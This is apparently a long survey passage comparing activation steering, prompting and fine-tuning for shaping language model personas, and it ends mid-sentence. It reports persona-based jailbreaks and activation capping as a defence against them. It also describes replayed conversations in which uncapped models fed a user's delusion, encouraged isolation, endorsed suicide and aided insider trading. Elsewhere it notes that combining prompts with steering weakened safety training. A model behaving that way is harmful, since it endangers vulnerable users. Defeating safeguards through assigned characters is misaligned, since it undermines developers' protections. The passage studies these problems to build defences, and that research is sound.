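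Steering sometimes failed or had side effects. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards agreeableness lowered its agreeableness score slightly, from 3.9 to 3.7. On Llama, steering towards low conscientiousness or high neuroticism reduced fluency to 3.4. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning, fell from 84% to 78% in two of the ten steering conditions, which seems more than the small fluctuation the researchers describe.

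Bhandari and colleagues compare their average gap of 2.64 with a gap of 2.6 for prompting in an earlier study. The two studies scored answers differently, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

*The Steerable Self* tests several kinds of steering on small Llama models. Adding a difference-of-means vector gave the most consistent dose response, whether raising or lowering a trait. At the best layer, it raised average judge scores by about 25%. The researchers also tried steering with vectors from probes, which are linear classifiers trained to detect a trait, and removing the trait's direction from the activations, but neither method reliably changed behaviour.

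### Why the Big Five results disagree

The disagreement comes partly from how the effects were measured. Bhandari and colleagues used a judge model, which can detect a modest average shift that a person reading a few answers would miss. But measurement can't explain why steering had no effect on the extraverted character's choices, which anyone could count. The type of task doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Bhandari and colleagues found large effects in written answers too.

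The way Frising and Balcells built the vector may matter more. A regression finds the direction that best predicts a trait, and this can differ from the direction in which the trait changes the activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers:

$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

Here $s$ is extraversion and $n$ is something unrelated, such as the length of the question. Subtracting the second number from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best detector is $w$ = (1, −1). But when extraversion rises by 1, only the first number changes, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering along $w$ would also lower the second number, although a real change in extraversion leaves that number the same.

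The clearest evidence of this gap comes from the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested detection and steering separately on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Difference-of-means vectors and probes detected concepts about equally well, scoring 0.942 and 0.940, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On steering, scored from 0 to 2, difference-of-means vectors reached 0.239 and probes only 0.098.

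Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found that the training text can matter even more. They compared six vectors for each Big Five trait. On open-ended questions, the best was a difference of means over first-person statements such as "I like to see the best in others", which had the strongest effect, or tied for it, in 89.5% of comparisons. Another difference of means, computed from the model's "Yes" and "No" answers about whether such statements described it, was strongest or tied in only 1.2%. Four vectors from probes trained on the same answers did no better than about 2%. So a difference of means has no clear advantage over probes when both use poor training text.

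A third possible reason is where the researchers added the vector. Frising and Balcells added theirs only at the last token of the prompt, so it could affect later tokens only through attention. Blas and colleagues added theirs while the model wrote its answer, and found that steering every token worked best, followed by steering every second token. Steering once before the answer starts may be enough to change which statements a model picks from a list, but the effect could easily fade over several paragraphs.

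| Study | Vector | Where it was added | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Regression on trait scores | Last prompt token, every layer | Little visible change |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Difference of means | Each generated token, two layers | Gap of about 2.1 points on Llama-3-8B |
| Blas and colleagues | Difference of means | Each answer token, one layer | Beat a personality prompt in 11 of 14 models |

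Llama 3.3 70B is also much larger than the other models, and none of these studies tried the more successful steering methods on it. The failure to override a character description is therefore evidence against only one method on one model. The experiment would be worth repeating with a difference-of-means vector applied at every answer token.

### Steering against a personality prompt

Blas and colleagues also compared steering directly with Personality Prompting, an established way of writing prompts for Big Five traits. They used 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about hypothetical situations, and GPT-5.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The overall score for a method combines its success in both directions:

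$$\Phi = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t}\left(\mu_{t,\uparrow} + 6 - \mu_{t,\downarrow}\right)$$

For each trait $t$, $\mu_{t,\uparrow}$ is the average rating when steering up and $\mu_{t,\downarrow}$ the average when steering down. A method that averages 4.5 on extraversion when steering up and 1.5 when steering down scores 9 out of a maximum of 10 on that trait.

Steering beat the prompt in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering scored 9.1 and the prompt 8.7. The three exceptions were all Gemma 3 models. On the largest Gemma 3 model, the prompt scored 9.0 and steering 7.5, and on the smallest, steering hardly worked. Using the prompt and the vector together beat either one alone in 13 of the 14 models.

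These results contradict *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), a study from six months earlier that found prompting was the most effective way to set both personality and emotion. Two researchers, Blas and Ferrara, worked on both studies. In the earlier study's emotion tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt with examples produced the intended emotion in 87.3% of open-ended answers, with coherence of 4.3 out of 5. A difference-of-means vector produced it in 74.6%, with coherence of 3.8. One probe vector, added at every layer, produced it in 92.4%, but coherence fell to 1.7.

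Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to their wider search for the right strength. Their unit of strength is half the distance between the high and low means at each layer. If the means are 20 apart at one layer and 2,000 apart at another, one unit is 10 at the first and 1,000 at the second. This lets them raise the strength in whole steps at every layer until the text stops being fluent. An earlier search that stopped at a small fixed number could have missed the best setting.

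This explanation is plausible, but the new study also used different training statements and left the prompt tokens unsteered, so it is unclear how much the strength search contributed. The comparison also slightly favoured steering, because the researchers picked the best layer and strength for each trait and direction but describe no similar search for better prompts. The answers were at most 64 tokens long and all began with "I would", so they are weak evidence of how either method performs in a full-length reply.

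The same experiment supports the idea that steering can adjust a trait's intensity. In 89% of cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the intended trait as steering strength rose from zero to its best value. Other traits often changed too, but not in the pattern seen in people. In human surveys, conscientious people tend to be less neurotic, but those two traits consistently moved in opposite directions in only one model. A developer who steers one Big Five trait should therefore measure all five.

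### Prompting's advantage on other tasks

Wu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for prompting on *AxBench*. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, responding to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which weights low scores heavily. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

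| Method | Average overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| Best trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting also improved more with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to about 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the difference-of-means method hardly improved.

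But *AxBench* is a poor guide to personality. Its concepts came from automatic labels for features inside Gemma 2, and many, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, are closer to topics or specific words than to dispositions. It is easy to prompt a model to mention a bridge, but a steering vector has to produce the mention without disrupting the rest of the answer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found a similar divide between personality traits and public figures. The choice of models may also have mattered, since steering did worst on the Gemma family in the Big Five comparison too.

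The last row of the table refers to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that badly chosen features caused much of the poor result. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the ones most likely to affect the model's output. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as a prompt.

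A week-long test of Auto Steer in early 2025 gave similar results. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, picks such features automatically. The test covered ten goals, such as being funny or professional, with 30 prompts each on two Llama models. A plain instruction matched or beat the tool on most goals. The tool also lowered coherence by about 0.6 on a five-point scale, and adding an instruction strengthened the behaviour but did not restore coherence. The test was small and informal, so these figures are only a rough guide.

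### Prompts and vectors together in summaries

Summaries are a useful test of combined methods because a reader can check them against the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of 13 models' summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers. Sentiment is the closest of these four properties to a persona trait.

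News summaries from the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, had an average sentiment of −0.08 under a neutral prompt. Asking for an optimistic summary raised the average to 0.27. A steering vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Larger models followed the prompt better, and on those models the two methods were about equally strong.

Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but strong steering made models repeat themselves and invent facts. When Braun and colleagues steered towards positive sentiment, for example, some summaries included happy events that weren't in the article. Invented facts are a serious problem for a cheerful assistant, and a coherence score may not reveal them.

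Adding a matching prompt reduced the steering strength needed. On Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move sentiment by roughly 0.5, but with the prompt a strength of 0.5 was enough. The combination could damage a summary more than steering alone at the same strength, especially above 1, but it has an advantage because it reaches the target before the damage becomes serious.

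Combining prompting with steering also weakened the effect of safety training. Neither the prompt nor moderate steering alone made the models write toxic summaries, and strong steering mostly made them repeat toxic words. With the prompt and steering together, some models wrote readable toxic text. A developer who lets users adjust a vector and write their own instructions would have to test the two together.

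### Copying the uneven push of a prompt

Ordinary steering pushes every token equally. *Steer Like the LLM* examines whether prompts do the same. The researchers first had a model write an answer under a prompt that called for sycophancy. They then ran the same answer through the model with and without that prompt and subtracted the activations at each token:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with prompt}} - h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

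The length of $\Delta_i$ measures how strongly the prompt affects token $i$. It was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, so a constant vector reproduces a prompt's effect poorly.

Their alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement, learns how hard to push each token from the token's own activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $\lambda(h)$ is the strength for this token. The researchers train $z$, $w$ and $b$ to reproduce the activations the prompt caused, using only answers in which the prompt succeeded.

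For example, let $w$ = (0.5, 0), $b$ = −1 and $\alpha$ = 1. A token with activation (4, 1) gets $\lambda$ = 1 and receives the whole vector. A token with activation (3, 1) gets $\lambda$ = 0.5 and receives half of it. A token with activation (1, 5) would get −0.5, which the formula replaces with 0, so the token stays unchanged.

The main persona test covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination. These are the average trait scores out of 100 when each method's answers are as coherent as the prompted ones:

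| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, token-specific strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, token-specific strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
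| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering every layer with token-specific strength beat the prompt on all three models, but only by about a point on the two Llama models. Varying the strength by token helped a lot when the researchers steered a single layer. When they steered every layer, it made little difference and lowered the score on the smallest model. This may be because later layers redistribute a constant push to the tokens where a prompt would have acted. Most of the improvement over ordinary persona vectors therefore comes from training the vectors and steering every layer.

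The method also beat prompting on the parts of *AxBench* the researchers used, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting beats every steering method therefore no longer holds on their benchmark. But on the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the user's question.

A developer still needs a working prompt to produce the training answers, which numbered about 1,000 per trait in the persona test before filtering. In effect, the method turns a successful prompt into an adjustable setting. It can't copy every prompt, because one direction can't represent an instruction that contains a variable, such as a request for a particular number of sections.

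### When to add a vector to a prompt

Prompting has several weaknesses of its own:

- **Intensity.** Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" do change the tone, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that prompts gave less control over intensity than vectors did. Moving from medium to high intensity in their prompt with examples raised the share of answers with the intended emotion only from 84.6% to 87.3%.
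- **Wording.** In *Steer Like the LLM*, two equivalent prompts for sycophancy often produced more different activations than a prompt and its trained replacement. This doesn't prove that the answers differed, but it is a reason to test each rewording.
- **Persistence.** Users can argue with an instruction or try to replace it, and its influence may fade in a long conversation, so some developers insert reminders.
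- **Timing.** A system prompt normally applies to the whole answer. Blas and colleagues switched vectors partway through an essay about *Finding Nemo*, so that the same fluent text changed character twice. They had to adjust the strengths by hand to keep it fluent.

In Frising and Balcells' experiment, a short description of an extraverted character in the prompt completely cancelled the steering vector. This is a counterexample to the argument, often made by supporters of steering, that it should resist a user's attempts to change the persona because the vector isn't part of the text. In all the successful combinations, the prompt and the vector pushed the same way, so they don't show which has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

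Combining steering with prompting can bring substantial gains when the two agree. *Steer Like the LLM* also covers formatting instructions, such as answering in a given number of sections. Adding a single-layer steering method to the prompt raised average accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points across four models, but coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points. For personality, the best evidence is still the Big Five comparison, in which the combination improved on the prompt alone by 5.6% to 21.9% in 13 models.

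A vector is most useful when a prompt produces the right character but leaves a trait too weak. The prompt can supply facts and explain when a joke would be inappropriate, while the vector slightly strengthens the trait. Suppose a homework assistant scores 10 for humour by default and 45 with a good prompt, and the developer wants 60. The vector then has to add 15 points instead of 50, so a lower strength may be enough. The developer should calibrate that strength with the final prompt in place.

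If the prompt already produces enough of the trait, adding a steering vector may mostly do harm, as Izawa and colleagues found with a Qwen model that was already funny. A developer should therefore start with the prompt, measure the trait and add steering only if the trait is still too weak.

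## Holding the Assistant character through long conversations

Persona drift can happen in two directions during a long conversation. A model can leave the default character its developer trained, usually a helpful and even-tempered assistant, or it can slip back into that default after a developer has given it a different character. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

### Locating the Assistant among 275 roles

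In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, lose their default character. The researchers adapted the persona-vector method from single traits to whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role from each model. A judge model labelled each answer by whether the model took on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations for another 1,200 answers given with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself".

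The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

$$v = \text{mean activation as the default Assistant} - \text{mean of the fully played roles}$$

A high projection onto the axis means the activations resemble the default Assistant's, and a low one means they resemble another character's.

As a check, Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone. In all three models, the main direction ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and analysts at the other. The default Assistant, which was not included in the analysis, was almost at one end of this direction and near the middle of the next nine. At the middle layer, the main direction and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71. So characters in these models seem to differ most in how much they resemble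 the Assistant. But in ordinary chats, all the character directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the activations.

Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. When Qwen is told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replies that it is Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. When steered further, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

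### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about personal problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The model under test had no system prompt.

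The projection stayed in the Assistant's range throughout coding conversations. It fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, in all three models and with all three simulated users. Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions, and Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because the users asked for particular literary voices.

A model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. The data fit this account better than one in which the character weakens with every turn. However, users write each message in response to the conversation so far, so a conversation that has turned dark tends to produce more dark messages.

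Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and the projection dropped at once. After the user made several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection rose back into the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. To judge when a persona is at risk, developers should therefore look at what users are asking about, not only at the number of turns.

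The axis measures how far a model is from its default Assistant character, not whether the new character is a good one, so a low projection doesn't guarantee bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues put Qwen into various roles with a first question and then asked for something harmful. The model complied more often when its first answer lay further from the Assistant, but the correlations across the models were moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon complied more often.

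### A floor under the projection

Activation capping, the remedy Lu and colleagues propose, leaves an activation alone unless its projection is too low:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the limit. Despite the name, the formula sets a minimum for the projection.

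For example, let $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\tau$ = 5. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 3 below the limit. The formula adds 3 times $v$, giving (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is exactly 5. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering at a strength of 3 would have added 3 times $v$ to both activations, raising the second one's projection to 10, which is further towards the Assistant than necessary.

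Capping one layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several neighbouring layers at every token. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 for Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 for Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

They set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-play and default answers, and they note that this is close to the Assistant's own average. This is a little puzzling because the Assistant sits at the high end of the axis and most of the collection came from role-play prompts, so the Assistant's average ought to lie well above the 25th percentile. They may have counted percentiles from the Assistant's end, which would explain the discrepancy. Anyone reproducing the method would do better to set the limit directly from the Assistant's average.

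Because the limit is set at the average, capping also acts more often than its description suggests. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, calls capping a light-touch method in its summary of the study because it intervenes only when activations leave the normal range. But if the Assistant's projections are bell-shaped around $\tau$, about half of its ordinary activations fall below the limit and get a push. These pushes would be frequent but small, averaging about 0.4 standard deviations over all tokens.

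### How much harm remains

The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character who would give them, such as a hacker or a cheating student. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% according to Lu and colleagues, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary.

These are relative reductions from a very high starting point. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models. The two capped models started somewhere in that range, so one can work out roughly what remained:

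| Harmful answers before capping | After a 60% fall | After a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3% (lowest of the three models) | 26.1% | 32.7% |
| 88.5% (highest of the three models) | 35.4% | 44.3% |

Even on the better figure, between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks still worked. When Lu and colleagues asked the same kinds of question without assigning a character, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore reverses much of the jailbreaks' effect but leaves the model far easier to misuse than it is with no character assigned. The harm figures seem fairly reliable, since the judge's ratings matched a human rater's on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers.

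Lu and colleagues found that capping preserved overall performance on four standard benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved some scores. They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken it. However, none of the benchmarks tests writing a story in an unusual voice, where a floor on Assistant-like activations seems most likely to reduce performance.

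### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Lu and colleagues tried four percentiles, layer ranges of three widths, and many positions in the network. They compared the settings by how much each reduced harm on the 1,100 jailbreaks and by the summed change in the four benchmark scores. They then reported the best setting's results on those same tests, and they describe no held-out set of jailbreaks or benchmark questions.

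Picking the luckiest of several dozen settings probably doesn't explain much of the fall in harm. With 1,100 prompts and a harm rate of around 30%, random error is about 1.4 percentage points, so this selection might exaggerate the fall by a few points. The finding of no lost ability is more vulnerable to selection. The instruction-following test has 541 questions, so a score of 85% has a random error of about 1.5 points. A search that favours settings with no visible loss will tend to find some where random error hides a small real loss. Summing the four changes also allows a gain in mathematics to cancel a loss in emotional intelligence. The coherence floor in *Persona Dosing* had a similar weakness on new questions.

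A larger uncertainty is whether the setting works against other kinds of attack. All the jailbreaks came from one dataset and worked by assigning the model a character, which is what the Assistant Axis measures. An attack that leaves the model sounding like a polite assistant might never trigger the cap.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

After choosing the setting, Lu and colleagues tried it on individual conversations. They took several in which a model had behaved badly and replayed the same user messages with capping on:

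- **Delusions.** A user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped one discussed AI consciousness with more caution and did not feed the delusion.
- **Isolation.** A user confided in Qwen about a trauma and withdrew from other people. Without capping, Qwen promised to be there forever and never suggested talking to anyone else. With capping, it was still supportive but encouraged contact with others.
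- **Suicidal thoughts.** A user who had grown attached to Llama hinted at suicide, and the uncapped model endorsed the idea. The capped model recognised the messages as signs of serious distress.

The insider-trading conversation had a similar outcome. The capped Qwen accepted the role of information broker but refused the harmful requests or steered them towards legal alternatives.

These results are the most persuasive for anyone running a public chatbot, because the users in the second and third conversations were not trying to break the model. They are also the weakest statistically, because the conversations had already gone badly and a model that samples its words at random might do better on a second attempt even without capping. Replaying each conversation several times without capping would have shown how much of the improvement was due to chance.

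Replaying fixed messages also can't show where the conversation would have gone. A real user who got a sober answer at turn 3 would write something different at turn 4, perhaps pushing harder or calming down, though Lu and colleagues found that the replayed messages still fitted the new answers reasonably well. They simulated most of the study's users with language models, and they call for a study with human participants to confirm the drift.

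The choice of models also limits the findings. None was a frontier model when the study came out, none had training in extended reasoning, and the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Reasoning before answering might help a model detect that a conversation has gone wrong, or it might move the model further into the character.

### Why a constant push can build up

One difference between capping and ordinary steering matters more as conversations grow. To avoid recomputing the whole conversation for each new token, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token at each attention layer. These are kept in the KV cache, and later tokens draw on them through attention. When a developer adds a steering vector while the model writes, it also changes the keys and values stored in later layers. The next answer is then affected both by its own steering and by the steering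 of earlier answers. The steered text also stays in the conversation, and language models tend to continue in the style of what they have already written.

As an invented example, suppose the vector adds a push of 1 to every answer, and each answer also gains half the average total push of the earlier answers. The total is 1 in the first answer, 1.5 in the second, about 1.63 in the third and about 1.81 in the tenth, and it slowly approaches 2. The effect nearly doubles even though the developer never changes the strength setting. With this kind of buildup, a calibration curve based on single answers may not hold at turn 10, and a strength that gave pleasant humour in a short test could make the text incoherent.

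Unlike a constant steering vector, a system prompt has an effect that varies from token to token, as *Steer Like the LLM* found. It also changes how the model processes the user's later messages, which a vector added only to the model's own tokens does not do directly. A prompt's effect can therefore adapt to the conversation, but it may also fade.

Several methods can limit the build-up. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored keys and values once instead of changing activations at every step, and presents this as more stable than ordinary steering. A single edit can't accumulate, although its influence might fade in a long conversation. A developer could also process each finished answer again without the steering vector and store the clean keys and values, which would take extra computation. This would remove only part of the effect, because the steered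 wording would remain. Capping is self-limiting because it doesn't push an activation that earlier answers have already lifted above $\tau$.

Whichever method a developer picks, the trait needs measuring late in a conversation as well as at the start.

### Drift in real coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found hardly any drift in coding, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found considerable drift using real sessions in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands for hours. Their benchmark draws on 57 sessions that 29 people donated from Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents.

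At various points, they copied the conversation and asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards so that the question couldn't affect the session. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that disclaims any preference scores high, and one that picks Python for its instant feedback scores low. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

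After one real session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after the filler. The drift usually came early. Of four Claude models examined more closely, Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Opus 4.1 didn't drift in 1,500 steps. Compaction, which automatically summarises old context when a session gets too long, did not reset the drift.

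The conflict with Lu and colleagues' findings is smaller than it looks. They measured activations while a model answered coding questions, whereas ContextEcho measures what a model says about itself when someone interrupts the coding. The early onset also agrees with their finding that recent context matters more than accumulated turns.

This drift may not be a failure. Having a favourite programming language harms nobody, and the measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 points with the main judge, 0.116 in the opposite direction with a GPT judge, and 0.037 with a consensus of five judges. Some models drift far more than others. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

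The practical downside was clearer in a test that did not use a judge. When asked for a single command and nothing else, the four Claude models wrote answers that were, on average, about four to seven times as long after a real session as after filler.

Ding, Yu and colleagues also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis. As they raised the strength, the projection recovered but the behaviour score fell slightly. They added a constant vector only at layer 32, so they didn't test capping at layers 46 to 53, and four strengths are too few to conclude that steering made behaviour worse. Still, the projection can recover without the behaviour improving, so a developer who monitors the axis in a live product has to keep scoring the answers too.

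### A short reminder and its placebo

Ding and colleagues' own remedy for drift, an anchor, requires no access to the model's internals. A developer inserts a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens into the conversation once. The exchange includes a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. It also includes an example of a brief answer, in which a request for a bare command is followed by only the command.

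Any interruption might snap a model out of the style of a long session, so the researchers also tested placebos with the same structure but unrelated content. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions:

| Text inserted | Score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| The anchor's instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
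| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

The anchor gained 1.37 points over no insertion, and the placebos gained between 0.36 and 0.62, so between about a quarter and nearly half of the benefit came from having any short, orderly exchange. The content of the inserted exchange made no detectable difference to how often models kept to a requested output format. They complied 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with a placebo.

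The rest of the gain on the personal questions is real, but a near-perfect score partly reflects the model following a fresh instruction. The anchor includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one of the five test questions is about what kind of code it finds most beautiful. Following the instruction may be all a developer needs, but it is weaker evidence that the model's general character has returned.

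On Claude Sonnet 5, scores stayed near the maximum for about 100 messages after the anchor was inserted, while the effect of a reminder of the session's original goal faded. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the anchor scored 3.00 as part of the conversation, but the same identity content scored 2.57 in the system prompt, perhaps because models give recent exchanges more weight.

### Repeating a custom persona

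Keeping up an assigned character is harder. For *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with total scores from 0 to 54.

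The researchers gave the model either a short instruction to remember the persona in its system prompt or the full persona description again. They did this either on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the specific behaviours that had faded.

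| What the model received | First score | Last score | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction on specific behaviours, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

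Without any intervention, the student lost almost three-quarters of the symptoms in 28 turns. The 87% in the last column overstates the overall result because it covers only the period after the second rating, when the interventions could begin to work. Even with specific instructions, the average score fell by 7.7 points, or 29%.

Waiting for drift before intervening had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule and didn't require fewer interventions. The fixed schedule used three per conversation, while the short reminder triggered by drift typically needed five. For most developers, repeating the full persona at regular intervals is the sensible starting point because it needs no monitoring.

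The success of specific instructions is promising but hard to interpret. The same questionnaire items guided the corrections and measured the outcome, so the model may have mentioned the right symptoms without becoming a more convincing student. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the condition combined several changes at once. They had no human ratings, and a persona that stays constant can still be a stereotype.

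The reminders wore off quickly. Under the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady across intervals that contained a prompt and fell by about 5 points across those that didn't. This looks very different from the anchor's 100 messages, but the anchor stayed in the conversation, whereas Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply. The anchor also described the character the model was already trained to have, while a reminder to be distractible and restless goes against that training. A developer could test how much each difference matters by leaving the persona reminders in the transcript.

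### When the wanted character isn't the Assistant

Capping along the Assistant Axis suits a company that wants only the default character. It could harm a custom persona, because it applies the same limit whether the developer chose the character or the model drifted into it. In Lu and colleagues' data, comedian and pirate are among the roles least similar to Qwen's default, and goofy and irreverent are among the least similar traits. For Llama, teacher is among the most similar roles, and patient is among the most similar traits.

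A floor on the projection would therefore probably leave the patient, slightly funny homework assistant as patient as before but make it less funny. Suppose the humour direction has a cosine of −0.4 with the Assistant Axis. Raising the projection onto the axis by 3 would then lower the position along the humour direction by 1.2. The drop would be largest for the funniest answers, since they start furthest below the floor. For the student in Leins and colleagues' study, capping might well speed up the drift it is supposed to prevent.

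The information-broker example suggests that the conflict isn't absolute, because the capped Qwen kept the role but dropped the crimes. But accepting a job title is a weak test of whether a model can hold a persona. To find out how much capping weakens a persona, someone would have to score a custom character's traits over a long conversation with and without capping.

Another option is to build the floor around the custom character. A developer could average the activations from the tutor's best answers, subtract the average for a range of other characters, including the default Assistant, and set $\tau$ at the tutor's typical projection. The same formula would then resist drift back to the default as well as drift into something stranger. But the model would lose the safety benefit of staying close to the Assistant, so the developer would have to repeat the jailbreak tests with the new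 floor.

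## Steering and fine-tuning compared for lasting characters

Reminders and activation capping work only while the developer keeps applying them. Character training instead changes the model's weights. If it succeeds, the new character becomes the default, so the model should have no older default to return to during a long conversation.

### From a written description to new weights

Leading companies publish little about how they train characters. Lambert reports that Anthropic first added character training with Claude 3, in 2024, and quotes Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on Claude's character, on the method. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model then writes user messages that relate to each trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

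The first open version of the process comes from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*. They gave 11 personas, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each combination of persona and model went through three stages:

1. **Constitution.** The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character. The humorous assistant, for instance, isn't afraid to tease people gently. They refined the statements after testing early versions of the models.
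2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same prompts without it. Training then taught the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. **Introspection.** The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as diary entries and biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on these texts.

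The training examples leave out the constitution, so the model learns to show the character without instructions.

Distillation uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair of answers:

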